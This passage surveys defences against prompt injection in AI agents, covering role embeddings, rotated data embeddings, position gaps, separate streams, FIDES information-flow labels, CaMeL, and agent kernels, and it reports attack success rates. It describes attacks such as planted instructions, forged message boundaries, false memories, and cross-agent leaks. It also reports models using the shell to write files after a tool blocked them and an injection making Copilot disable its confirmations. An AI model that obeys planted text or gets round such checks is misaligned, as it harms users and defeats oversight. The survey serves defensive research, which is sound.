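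The memory experiments include a related failure that adding a secret value to the reminder after each document wouldn't have prevented. The reminder was genuine, and the search that produced the original attack had no information about the defence, so the planted text can't have been written to imitate it. GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory about 70% of the time. Planted requests of this kind are often phrased as if the user had typed them, so the model may have mistaken the attacker's words for the user's.

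A genuine message can also contain an attacker's words, as when Claude Code's reminders quote an edited file. In one of Pulipaka and colleagues' setups, the runtime puts all saved memories into the system prompt of later conversations. A sentence saved from an untrusted document then reappears in the most trusted part of the context, without the markers that once surrounded it. If the runtime stamped everything it wrote there with a session value, it would authenticate the attacker's sentence too. To prevent this, a program would have to keep the "untrusted" label on the sentence when it became a memory, and enforce that label without relying on the model.

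## Marking the source inside the model: role embeddings and separate streams

Written labels, secret values and signatures reach the model as tokens in its text, so they protect an agent only as well as the model interprets them. Several research groups have instead built the label into the numbers that represent each token. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers looked up in a table. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a system message as in a stranger's email. If the embedding also depended on the source, every word would carry a mark that the runtime sets and that nobody can reproduce by typing text.

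### One word, two vectors

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give the model a role number along with each token: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. If xₘ is the m-th token and hₘ is its role number, the first layer receives

vₘ = E(xₘ) + S(hₘ),

where E is the usual table of embeddings and S is a small extra table with one vector per role. The model learns the vectors in S during fine-tuning, together with its other weights. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, four roles add only 16,384 numbers to learn.

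*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes instructions from data without adding parameters to the model. It leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. To do this, it splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁).

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and "delete" was (3, 1). Suppose also that a model with role vectors had learned (0.5, 0) for the user and (−1, 0.5) for data. The word would then enter each model as follows.

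| Design | "delete" typed by the user | "delete" in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Learned role vectors | (3.5, 1) | (2, 1.5) |
| 90-degree rotation | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. In two dimensions, "delete" in an email could coincide with another word in an instruction whose embedding happened to be (−1, 3). Thousands of dimensions make this very unlikely. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on one model, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

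If an attacker types a fake message boundary into an email, the boundary and the text after it both get data vectors. This should hold even if faulty software turns the typed marker into a real special token, because the runtime assigns the role to the whole email.

### How well the vectors resisted attacks

Zverev and colleagues tested rotation on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained plain pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks, and marked the instruction and the material in each task separately. They trained the comparison models the same way, with special tokens around each part.

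The separation test added an unrelated request to either the instruction or the data. A model scored well if it carried out the request in the first case but not the second. Rotation raised the score on every model, by 12 to 44 percentage points.

It also reduced the average success rate of planted instructions, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of emails, web pages and other documents. On attacks from the StruQ project that try to make the model print "hacked", the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The reductions varied widely between models. The success rate of StruQ attacks fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but barely changed on Llama 2 7B, going from 44.3% to 43.7%.

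General usefulness, as judged by GPT-4, changed by less than three points on every model. But in the separation test, Mistral followed only 25.3% of the instructions it should have, compared with 45.0% without rotation. Zverev and colleagues call this the single exception and attribute it to a brittle measure. Llama 3.1 8B also dropped, however, from 70.3% to 63.0%, while Qwen3 8B rose by about as much, so the measure may indeed be noisy.

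The evidence on learned role vectors is contradictory. Wu and colleagues found a clear benefit, as did Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) when testing a rival design in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*. Zverev and colleagues found almost no benefit. The table compares average success rates for the same four types of StruQ attack on models trained without examples of attacks.

| Study | Model | Special tokens only | With role vectors |
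|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Zverev and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 45.3% | 44.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 33.4% |
| Zverev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 42.1% |

The studies used different versions of the training data and different settings, which may explain the disagreement. If so, the benefit of role vectors depends on training details that no one has identified. Wu and colleagues also found that, with ordinary training data, role vectors had no effect unless special tokens separated the parts of the prompt. Without those tokens, 17 kinds of attack succeeded about 75% of the time with or without the vectors.

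All the attacks in the table, and the others that Zverev and colleagues used, are fixed texts. Wu and colleagues ran two tests with attacks that adapt. In the first, GPT-4o repeatedly refined planted instructions to make Llama 3 8B print "hacked". Role vectors lowered the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% on a model with ordinary training, but only from 34.6% to 30.3% on a model that had also been trained on conflicting instructions.

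The second test used adaptive jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, and the models with role vectors resisted at most two. Wu and colleagues hadn't expected the vectors to help here. A jailbreak comes from the user and the vectors correctly mark it as user text, so there is no false role for them to reveal.

### A gap in the numbering

Models also receive a position number for each token, which they use to track word order. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, use these numbers to mark the boundary between roles. They leave a gap of size d after the system message, so if its last token has position k, the user's first token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. For example, if the system message takes up positions 0 to 8 and d is 512, the user's message starts at 521. Within each message, the tokens keep their normal order.

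Wang and colleagues suspected that hierarchy training teaches models to recognise attacks rather than roles, so they looked for a signal that would be hard for a model to ignore. They had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 method, then added a sentence lifting the restrictions in the system message. The tuned model correctly refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message. But it also refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system message, which had the authority to lift its own restrictions. Without the tuning, the refusal rates were 100% and 74%, respectively.

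The test used only 50 prompts, and a system message that states a rule and then cancels it is odd enough to justify some refusals. But the result adds to the worry that such training makes models ignore genuine notices, including those that restore a permission.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as material to work on or as a request. Llama learned to associate certain tasks, such as checking grammar, with the system role. After they fixed that, it treated the text nearest the beginning as the system's, much as Ye and colleagues later found in gpt-oss-20b. In one test, adding a few general sentences before the real instruction reduced its accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

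Adding examples with the contents of the system and user messages swapped fixed the first habit. The table shows how much this helped Llama compared with the position gap, measured by the share of attacks the model handled correctly.

| Attack set | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with a gap | Ordinary training plus swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, requests to summarise | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
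| Gandalf, requests to ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the system message | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking the task | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap helped on three of the four sets, but the swapped examples helped much more on the two hard ones. Using both the gap and the swapped examples worked better than using swapped examples alone. The gap reduced usefulness only slightly, with Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks falling from 98% without a gap to 96% with a gap of 512. All the attacks were fixed texts collected from online games.

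A gap in position numbers also marks the role less directly than a role vector does. Position 600 might belong to a user's message or to a long system message, so the model has to detect the gap to tell which. Wang and colleagues tested only two roles, but an agent's context can contain dozens of messages that alternate between user, model and tools.

### Vectors that depend on context

A role vector shifts every word in a message by the same amount, whatever the word means. Ma and colleagues suspected that this interferes with the model's understanding, and in their tests role vectors did lower a usefulness score from 84.2 to 78.6. Their own design adds a third vector to the sum:

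vₘ = E(xₘ) + S(hₘ) + λcₘ,

where λ is a learned weight and cₘ depends on the context. To compute cₘ, the model first summarises each part of the prompt separately, so that planted text cannot blend into the user's request at this stage. It then lets the summaries influence one another.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B both with and without attack examples. They tested it on the StruQ attacks and on a harder set they wrote for conversations with several tool calls. In the harder attacks, a tool result contains a claim that the user's task is finished and the user is satisfied, followed by a new instruction. The table gives average attack success rates.

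| Attacks | Attack examples in training | Special tokens only | Role vectors | Role and context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | No | 50.7% | 33.4% | 26.3% |
| StruQ | Yes | 15.4% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Tool conversations | No | 56.7% | 57.5% | 44.9% |
| Tool conversations | Yes | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

Context vectors recovered most of the lost usefulness, with a score of 83.6, and reduced attacks in every row of the table. Without attack examples, plain role vectors did not reduce attacks in tool conversations, which is discouraging for agents. Attack examples alone reduced those attacks far more than the new architecture alone did. However, the examples resembled the test attacks, and Ma and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound. They tested an optimised attack separately from the attacks in the table, which are fixed texts.

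The context vector is also less secure than a fixed mark. An attacker can't change S(hₘ), but cₘ depends partly on the attacker's own words, so searching for the right wording might let them shift cₘ in their favour.

### Separate streams

In *Multi-stream LLMs* (2026), Su and colleagues split the roles into separate streams instead of marking tokens in a shared sequence. Edelman and colleagues explain that training can then show the model directly which tokens come from which role.

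In principle, this stops counterfeit boundaries from working, because no marker inside an email can move its text out of the tool stream.

The model still has to combine the streams to do its job. An assistant that adds a clinic appointment to a calendar needs the date from the email, so text in the tool stream must affect its actions. A planted instruction could affect them in the same way unless the model has learned to use tool text only as information.

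Su and colleagues report better resistance to prompt injection. But Edelman and colleagues point out that neither this work nor the studies of role vectors and position gaps tested forged special tokens, which beat nearly every model in Edelman and colleagues' own tests. The Wu and Zverev teams did test a milder version, in which a document contains a fake answer and a new instruction under plain headings such as "Response". This was the strongest StruQ attack against models with ordinary training. In the Wu team's tests, role vectors lowered its success rate from 92.8% to 59.6%.

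### When the model has the mark and still obeys

A mark in the embedding guarantees only that the first layer receives the correct source label. Later layers must still give that label more weight than the style of the text, which ordinary models tend to follow.

Zverev and colleagues tested whether information about the source persists through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B by training a simple classifier on each layer to distinguish instructions from data. With either role vectors or rotation, the classifier was perfectly accurate at the start. In later layers, accuracy with role vectors fell to about the level of a model without them, while rotation kept it higher. StruQ attacks still succeeded 41.3% of the time on this model with rotation. As with the role signal that Yu and colleagues studied, the model often didn't act on source information that a classifier could read.

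The rotation does have some effect on behaviour. When the researchers gave planted instructions the embeddings of real instructions and changed nothing else, the model carried them out almost twice as often. They also tracked a direction in the hidden states that is active when the model reads an instruction. This direction was wrongly active on 39% of the tokens in planted instructions in the ordinary model, and on 15% with rotation.

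Wu and colleagues made a similar change by giving outside data the user's role vector. In a model trained on ordinary data, this lowered resistance to simple planted instructions from 82.2% to 76.4%, still well above the 64.4% of a model without role vectors. Most of the improvement therefore remained even with the wrong vector. In a model also trained on conflicting instructions, the same change lowered resistance from 87.0% to 76.9%, below the 83.7% of a model with the same training but no role vectors. The second model seems to have learned to rely more on the role vectors.

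This fits Edelman and colleagues' finding that honest conversations alone don't teach a model to rely on the true source. Examples in which style and source disagree, such as those Wang and colleagues created by swapping messages, encourage the model to use the mark. Rotation may help even without such examples because rotated words no longer resemble the instructions in the model's pretraining data.

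Runtime notes would probably need their own mark. Rotation, as tested, separates only instructions from data. In a general assistant, the user's requests and the runtime's notes would therefore carry the same mark, and a user could still forge a note. Zverev and colleagues suggest adding rotations for more levels but leave this to future work. Role vectors already separate system text from user text, and Wu and colleagues suggest adding roles where an application needs them.

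Because the mark applies to each token, a "runtime" role could let the runtime append a note to a tool result and still mark the note as its own, which message labels can't do. The runtime would have to leave any text it quotes, such as lines from an edited file, marked as data. None of these studies tested such notes.

### Retraining and adoption

Trying these designs on small models takes modest compute. Each of Zverev and colleagues' training runs took at most two to three hours on eight H100 GPUs, and they tried 16 combinations of settings, so a full search took at most 384 GPU-hours per model. Ma and colleagues trained on a single A100, and their design added 1.67% to the model's parameters and made it 3.9% slower to run.

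A position gap is easier to add to an existing product, because Wang and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and trained only a small set of additional weights. The other groups fine-tuned all the weights of plain pretrained models. A frontier laboratory using their method would have to repeat the long, expensive training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and change its serving software to send a role with every token.

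There is little evidence that frontier laboratories have done this. None of these groups reports results on a frontier model, and Edelman and colleagues describe modern models as reading a single stream of tokens. A company could add role vectors to a closed model without announcing it. If OpenAI or Anthropic has done so, the vectors didn't stop Edelman and colleagues' forged user messages. Developers who use these models through an API can't add the vectors because they can't access the embeddings.

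## Enforcing authority outside the model: FIDES, CaMeL and agent kernels

The runtime carries out a model's tool calls, so it can also block them. A developer who can't retrain the model can store labels for each piece of text in the runtime's memory and write code that checks them before a tool runs. The model doesn't have to interpret or respect these labels. If a web page falsely states that a ban on sending mail has been lifted, and the model then tries to send mail, the code still blocks the call.

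### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built FIDES, a system of this kind, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Information-flow control is an older computer security technique that tracks where data came from and where it may go. In May 2026 Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and explained it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

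FIDES gives each piece of text two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the text. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the text or, in the simplest version, is "public" or "private". Developers attach the labels where data enters the system. For example, a mail tool could mark the body of every outside email as untrusted and list the sender and recipients as its readers.

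The labels then spread. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. The output is untrusted if anything in the context is untrusted. If the items in the context have reader lists R₁ to Rₙ, only people on every list may read the output:

R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Adding text can shrink R but never enlarge it, however the text is worded. A fake system note inside an email gets the same labels as the rest of the email.

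Before a tool runs, the code can make two checks. A consequential tool, such as one that pays a bill or sends mail, runs only if the request is trusted. A tool that sends data out runs only if every recipient is in R.

Suppose a user asks her agent whether a supplier's latest email needs a reply. The email contains a planted instruction to send the firm's salary file to an outside address, and the model tries to follow it.

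| Step | What happens | Integrity of the context | Who may read the agent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes her request | Trusted | Everyone |
| 2 | The agent reads the supplier's email | Untrusted | The user and the supplier |
| 3 | The agent opens the salary file, which only the user and the head of personnel may read | Untrusted | The user |
| 4 | The agent asks to send the file to the outside address | Untrusted | The user, so the code refuses |

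Opening a file has no outside effect, so the code allows step 3. The request in step 4 fails both checks. If the planted instruction had instead been to send a public price list to the supplier, the reader check would have passed, because the supplier was already a permitted reader after step 2, but the integrity check would still have stopped the email.

These rules can also block legitimate tasks. If the user asks the agent to read the supplier's email and then send the price list to a colleague, every request the agent makes after reading the email is untrusted, including the one to send the price list. FIDES reduces this problem by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted, so the agent can send the price list. The model can also forward the email to anyone on the email's reader list by passing the variable's name to the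 mail tool, without reading the email itself.

When the model needs information from the email, it can ask a second, quarantined model, which reads the variable but has no tools. The runtime can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker who fools the quarantined model can flip that answer but can't use it to insert a command into the main model's context. A developer may decide that a single untrusted yes or no is safe enough to act on. The developer can also set different rules for different parts of a request, such as allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address.

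### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed attack. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with a version that hides data in variables but cannot inspect them. The completion rates below are averages over the benchmark's four sets of tasks, measured without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks, no checks | Successful attacks, with checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
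|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, which shows that hiding text from the model isn't enough when the model can choose to read it. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, but far fewer than the ordinary agent completed with the checks off.

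The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues scored the attacks and labelled the data. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which they removed after reading the records. Across all the agents, they removed cases where the code had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed some text without changing the agent's choice of tools. They also labelled every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, but a developer labelling real tools would not have a list of the fields attackers will use.

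### A planner that never reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. It builds on Willison's dual-model pattern, in which a privileged model chooses the actions and a quarantined model handles untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL turns this pattern into a program. For the user who wants her clinic appointment in the calendar, it would work like this:

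1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short Python program that fetches the clinic's latest email, asks the quarantined model for the date and time in it, and enters them in the calendar.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the email in a variable that the planner never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date and time. It has no tools.
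4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from and whether the security policy allows them to go there.

A planted command to forward the user's mail reaches only the quarantined model, and the program contains no line that sends mail. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong date. CaMeL protects the choice of actions, but it protects the data passed between them only to the extent that the policy in step 4 does.

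*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the original AgentDojo evaluation showed nearly all successful injections eliminated, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later measurements on other models support the claim about injections better than the claim about ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams in which a lead agent delegates to specialists, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model and setting. They used no data policies, so the results reflect the split alone. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

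On AssetOpsBench, another test of delegated work, the same arrangement lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so the researchers had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool.

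Other tasks don't fit a plan made in advance. When a user asks an agent to do whatever is due today on her to-do list, the steps are only in the list. CaMeL can write a plan with branches, such as creating an event only if an email asks for a meeting, but it can't branch to an action the planner didn't foresee. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads, and 16 of these are in the banking and Slack sets. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

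The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. It never reached the lead agent's planner, but the lead agent's program included a summary of the data in a message to a second agent, which sends notifications. The second agent treats messages from the lead agent as its user's words, so its planner treated the planted instruction as a trusted request and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such team of agents with an untrusted data source has this weakness if some request leads one agent to pass on what it read. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. After that change, no attack succeeded,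 and the score on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

### What a kernel guarantees

In an operating system, a program can run any computation in its own memory, but it must go through the kernel to open a file or send data over a network. The processor enforces this by running the kernel at its most privileged level, called ring 0 on common processors, and ordinary programs at a lower one.

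Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven exist in essentially the same form. Another 26 exist, but their protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that the agent can bypass by another route. They found no counterpart for 65, most of which are protections, such as separate privilege levels and logs that a program can't alter.

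For control signals, the most important difference between an operating system kernel and an agent is how the next step is chosen. A kernel decides which program runs next by a fixed policy, which the text of an open document doesn't affect. An agent's model chooses the next tool after reading everything in its context, including web pages and error messages. Whoever wrote that text can therefore influence which tool runs, and the tool runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent.

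Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for the part of a system that checks access. It must check every access, the programs it governs must not be able to change it, and it must be simple enough to verify. Rules in a system prompt fail all three. The trained instruction hierarchy partly meets the first and fails the others. Information-flow control and dual-model designs meet the first two and partly meet the third.

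Placing a check outside the model isn't sufficient, as the team's experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI show. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approvals, but the check doesn't cover the command line. In all five runs with a real model in that mode, the model used the command line to write the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

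In another experiment, the researchers added a false record to a saved session, in the program's own format, and resumed the session. Each of the three programs loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. No model could detect this forgery, because the false message arrives with a genuine label. An attacker would need write access to the saved session to do this.

An ordinary kernel can't close these gaps alone, because it doesn't interpret the meaning of text. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) points out that a command planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about files or network connections. It proposes an additional layer between agents and the operating system that verifies who is acting, labels and filters incoming text, tracks the origin of stored memories, and checks that a tool does only what the agent declared. This last check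 covers individual requests to the operating system's kernel, so a tool can't start a second program with broader permissions unnoticed.

AgentKernel's design would address the saved-memory problem, in which a sentence from an untrusted document later appears in a system prompt without its label. But AgentKernel is a proposal with a security argument, and "non-bypassable" is a design goal that depends on how well someone builds the system.

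In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built and tested a related system, Arbiter-K, which treats the model's output as proposals and tracks which earlier text each proposal depends on. It intercepted 76% to 95% of unsafe operations in two agent frameworks, whose own guardrails had caught fewer than 9%. In one framework, it wrongly blocked fewer than 6% of harmless operations. Even code that always applies its rules can miss attacks that the rules don't cover.

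### Proofs, measurements and proposals

The words "guarantee" and "deterministic" appear throughout this literature, but the evidence behind them varies.

| Claim | Basis | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES can block forbidden direct flows of secret data | Mathematical proof | That observers learn nothing from which tools the agent calls |
| FIDES with checks stopped every AgentDojo attack | Measurement with GPT-4o | Resistance to attackers who adapt |
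| CaMeL in each agent cuts attacks on agent teams to 0.2% on average | Measurement on five models | The same |
| Arbiter-K intercepts 76–95% of unsafe operations | Measurement on two frameworks | What would stop the rest |
| Agents lack 65 of 116 operating-system mechanisms | Mostly analysis; experiments cover 25 mechanisms | How often attacks succeed |
| AgentKernel would check every step of an agent's work | Proposal | Any measured attack rate |

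The first row means that an agent can still leak information through whether it sends a message. Suppose it sends a harmless message only if a secret file mentions a certain name. The message contains nothing from the file, but anyone who sees whether it arrives learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks, because that would mean banning almost every outgoing message once the agent had read anything secret.

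*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives the strongest proofs, which are machine-checked. They cover simplified agents whose language model may obey any planted instruction at the worst possible moment. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. A defence protects integrity if the reference agent could also produce every sequence of actions that an attacker can cause.

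For example, suppose an agent has to pay an invoice in an email. A planted instruction to change the payee doesn't count as a breach, because the attacker could have written a different payee on the invoice. An instruction to make a second payment is a breach, because the reference agent pays only once.

By this standard, removing every tool that a planted instruction could call prevents both hijacked actions and leaks, provided the tools are removed before the agent reads any untrusted text. It isn't enough to lock the tools after the first untrusted read, or to mark untrusted text and ask the model to disregard instructions in it. But removing the tools also blocks legitimate work, because an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice can't pay the invoice. Restricting payments to a list of approved payees blocks less of this work, but an attacker could still cause a second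 payment to someone on the list.

### Limiting actions and limiting text

These systems mainly protect the user from third parties. FIDES assumes the user is trustworthy, so it normally treats her messages in the context as trusted, and it doesn't check replies to her.

Suppose a user persuades the model to write instructions for making a poison, which the developer has forbidden. The model calls no tool, so the code has no call to block. The text comes from what the model learned in training rather than from a labelled source. FIDES allows a developer to add a check on replies, but the labels record where text came from and who may read it, not whether it is dangerous. The developer would need a classifier or another model to judge that, and either can make mistakes.

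A check on replies would help if the forbidden text were a document. For example, if the user isn't on a salary file's reader list, the check can stop the agent from showing her the file, however well she argues.

The checks also do little when the user has permission to take an action. An employee who is allowed to send email can persuade the model to write an abusive message to a colleague. Her request is trusted and the colleague is allowed to read the message, so both checks pass and the override succeeds even though every label is correct.

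Code can enforce a developer's rule on users when the rule has exact terms. For example, a refund tool can reject any amount above £50, even if the user persuades the model to request more. Code can't enforce a rule to give refunds only for good reasons, because someone or something has to judge the reason.

Control signals also divide into those the runtime can enforce and those that depend on the model. To ban email for a session, a runtime can disable the mail tool and use its note to the model only to explain why. If an attacker then forges a notice that the ban is over, the worst result is a failed request. The runtime can't enforce a reminder to be careful with medical advice by disabling a tool, so the reminder works only if the model follows it.

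Developers sometimes let the model make decisions that ordinary code could make. Dongol examined recorded rounds of Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts that should grant access only to someone who enters a secret password. One 18-character input got past 43 players' prompts without containing any of their passwords. Dongol selected these examples, so they don't show how often the trick works, but they do show why a model shouldn't check passwords. An ordinary program that compares the input with the password stops the attack completely.

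A model's reply can also trigger an action after it leaves the model. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot include an image in its answer, with the user's data in the image's web address. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. A system that treats replies as harmless has to make sure the program displaying them doesn't act on them.

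### Lost tasks, tired users and slow adoption

These defences can make agents less useful, but the FIDES and CaMeL papers argue that the loss is smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, compared with 8 points more with GPT-4o. CaMeL also reduced usefulness least with the strongest models. I think better models can reduce losses from mistakes such as confusing two variables, but they don't help with tasks that require an agent to follow instructions in a document. A better model can't make such a document trustworthy, so someone has to approve it or accept the risk.

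A newer version of the objection is that strong models hardly need the protection. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lost tasks without measurably improving security. The researchers caution that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and that adaptive attacks in large tests have broken every frontier model included. Even GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% per planted instruction in OpenAI's tests matters if the agent can move money and the attacker can keep trying. For an agent that only drafts text for a person to read, though, 13 points of usefulness is a lot to give up.

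Approval prompts are the usual way to recover blocked tasks. Agent Framework can turn a refusal into a permission request that names the tool and the label that caused the problem. But people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading, which removes the protection the code was supposed to provide. Costa and colleagues give this fatigue as a reason for building FIDES. An attacker can also write text that makes approval seem reasonable.

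It helps to ask the user for approval less often and to make each request specific. FIDES asks less often by keeping untrusted text out of the context, so that fewer tool calls break a rule and need approval. In Dongol's models, approving a tool is unsafe because a planted instruction can use up the approval on its own call, while approving one exact call, including its recipient and contents, is safe. The proof takes the user's approval as given, so it offers no protection if she approves the attacker's call.

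The agent must also be unable to turn off the confirmation prompts. In 2025, researchers found that a planted instruction could make GitHub Copilot disable the confirmation it needed before running commands, by changing a settings file that it could edit without the user's approval. Later versions of Visual Studio Code, the editor Copilot runs in, prompt the user before an agent edits such files.

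Adoption has been slow. The experimental release came a year after the FIDES paper, and Microsoft writes that most agents in production still rely on a defensive system prompt or a manually written list of permitted actions. Developers have to label their data sources, describe their tools' outputs and decide who may read which data. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider describing the outputs a modest, one-time job, and Agent Framework lets developers add the checks later without rewriting their tools.

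Partial adoption is risky because, in the current release, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If that tool reads email, instructions planted in a message would be labelled as trusted. The company has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but an agent with many unlabelled tools would stop working until someone labelled them.
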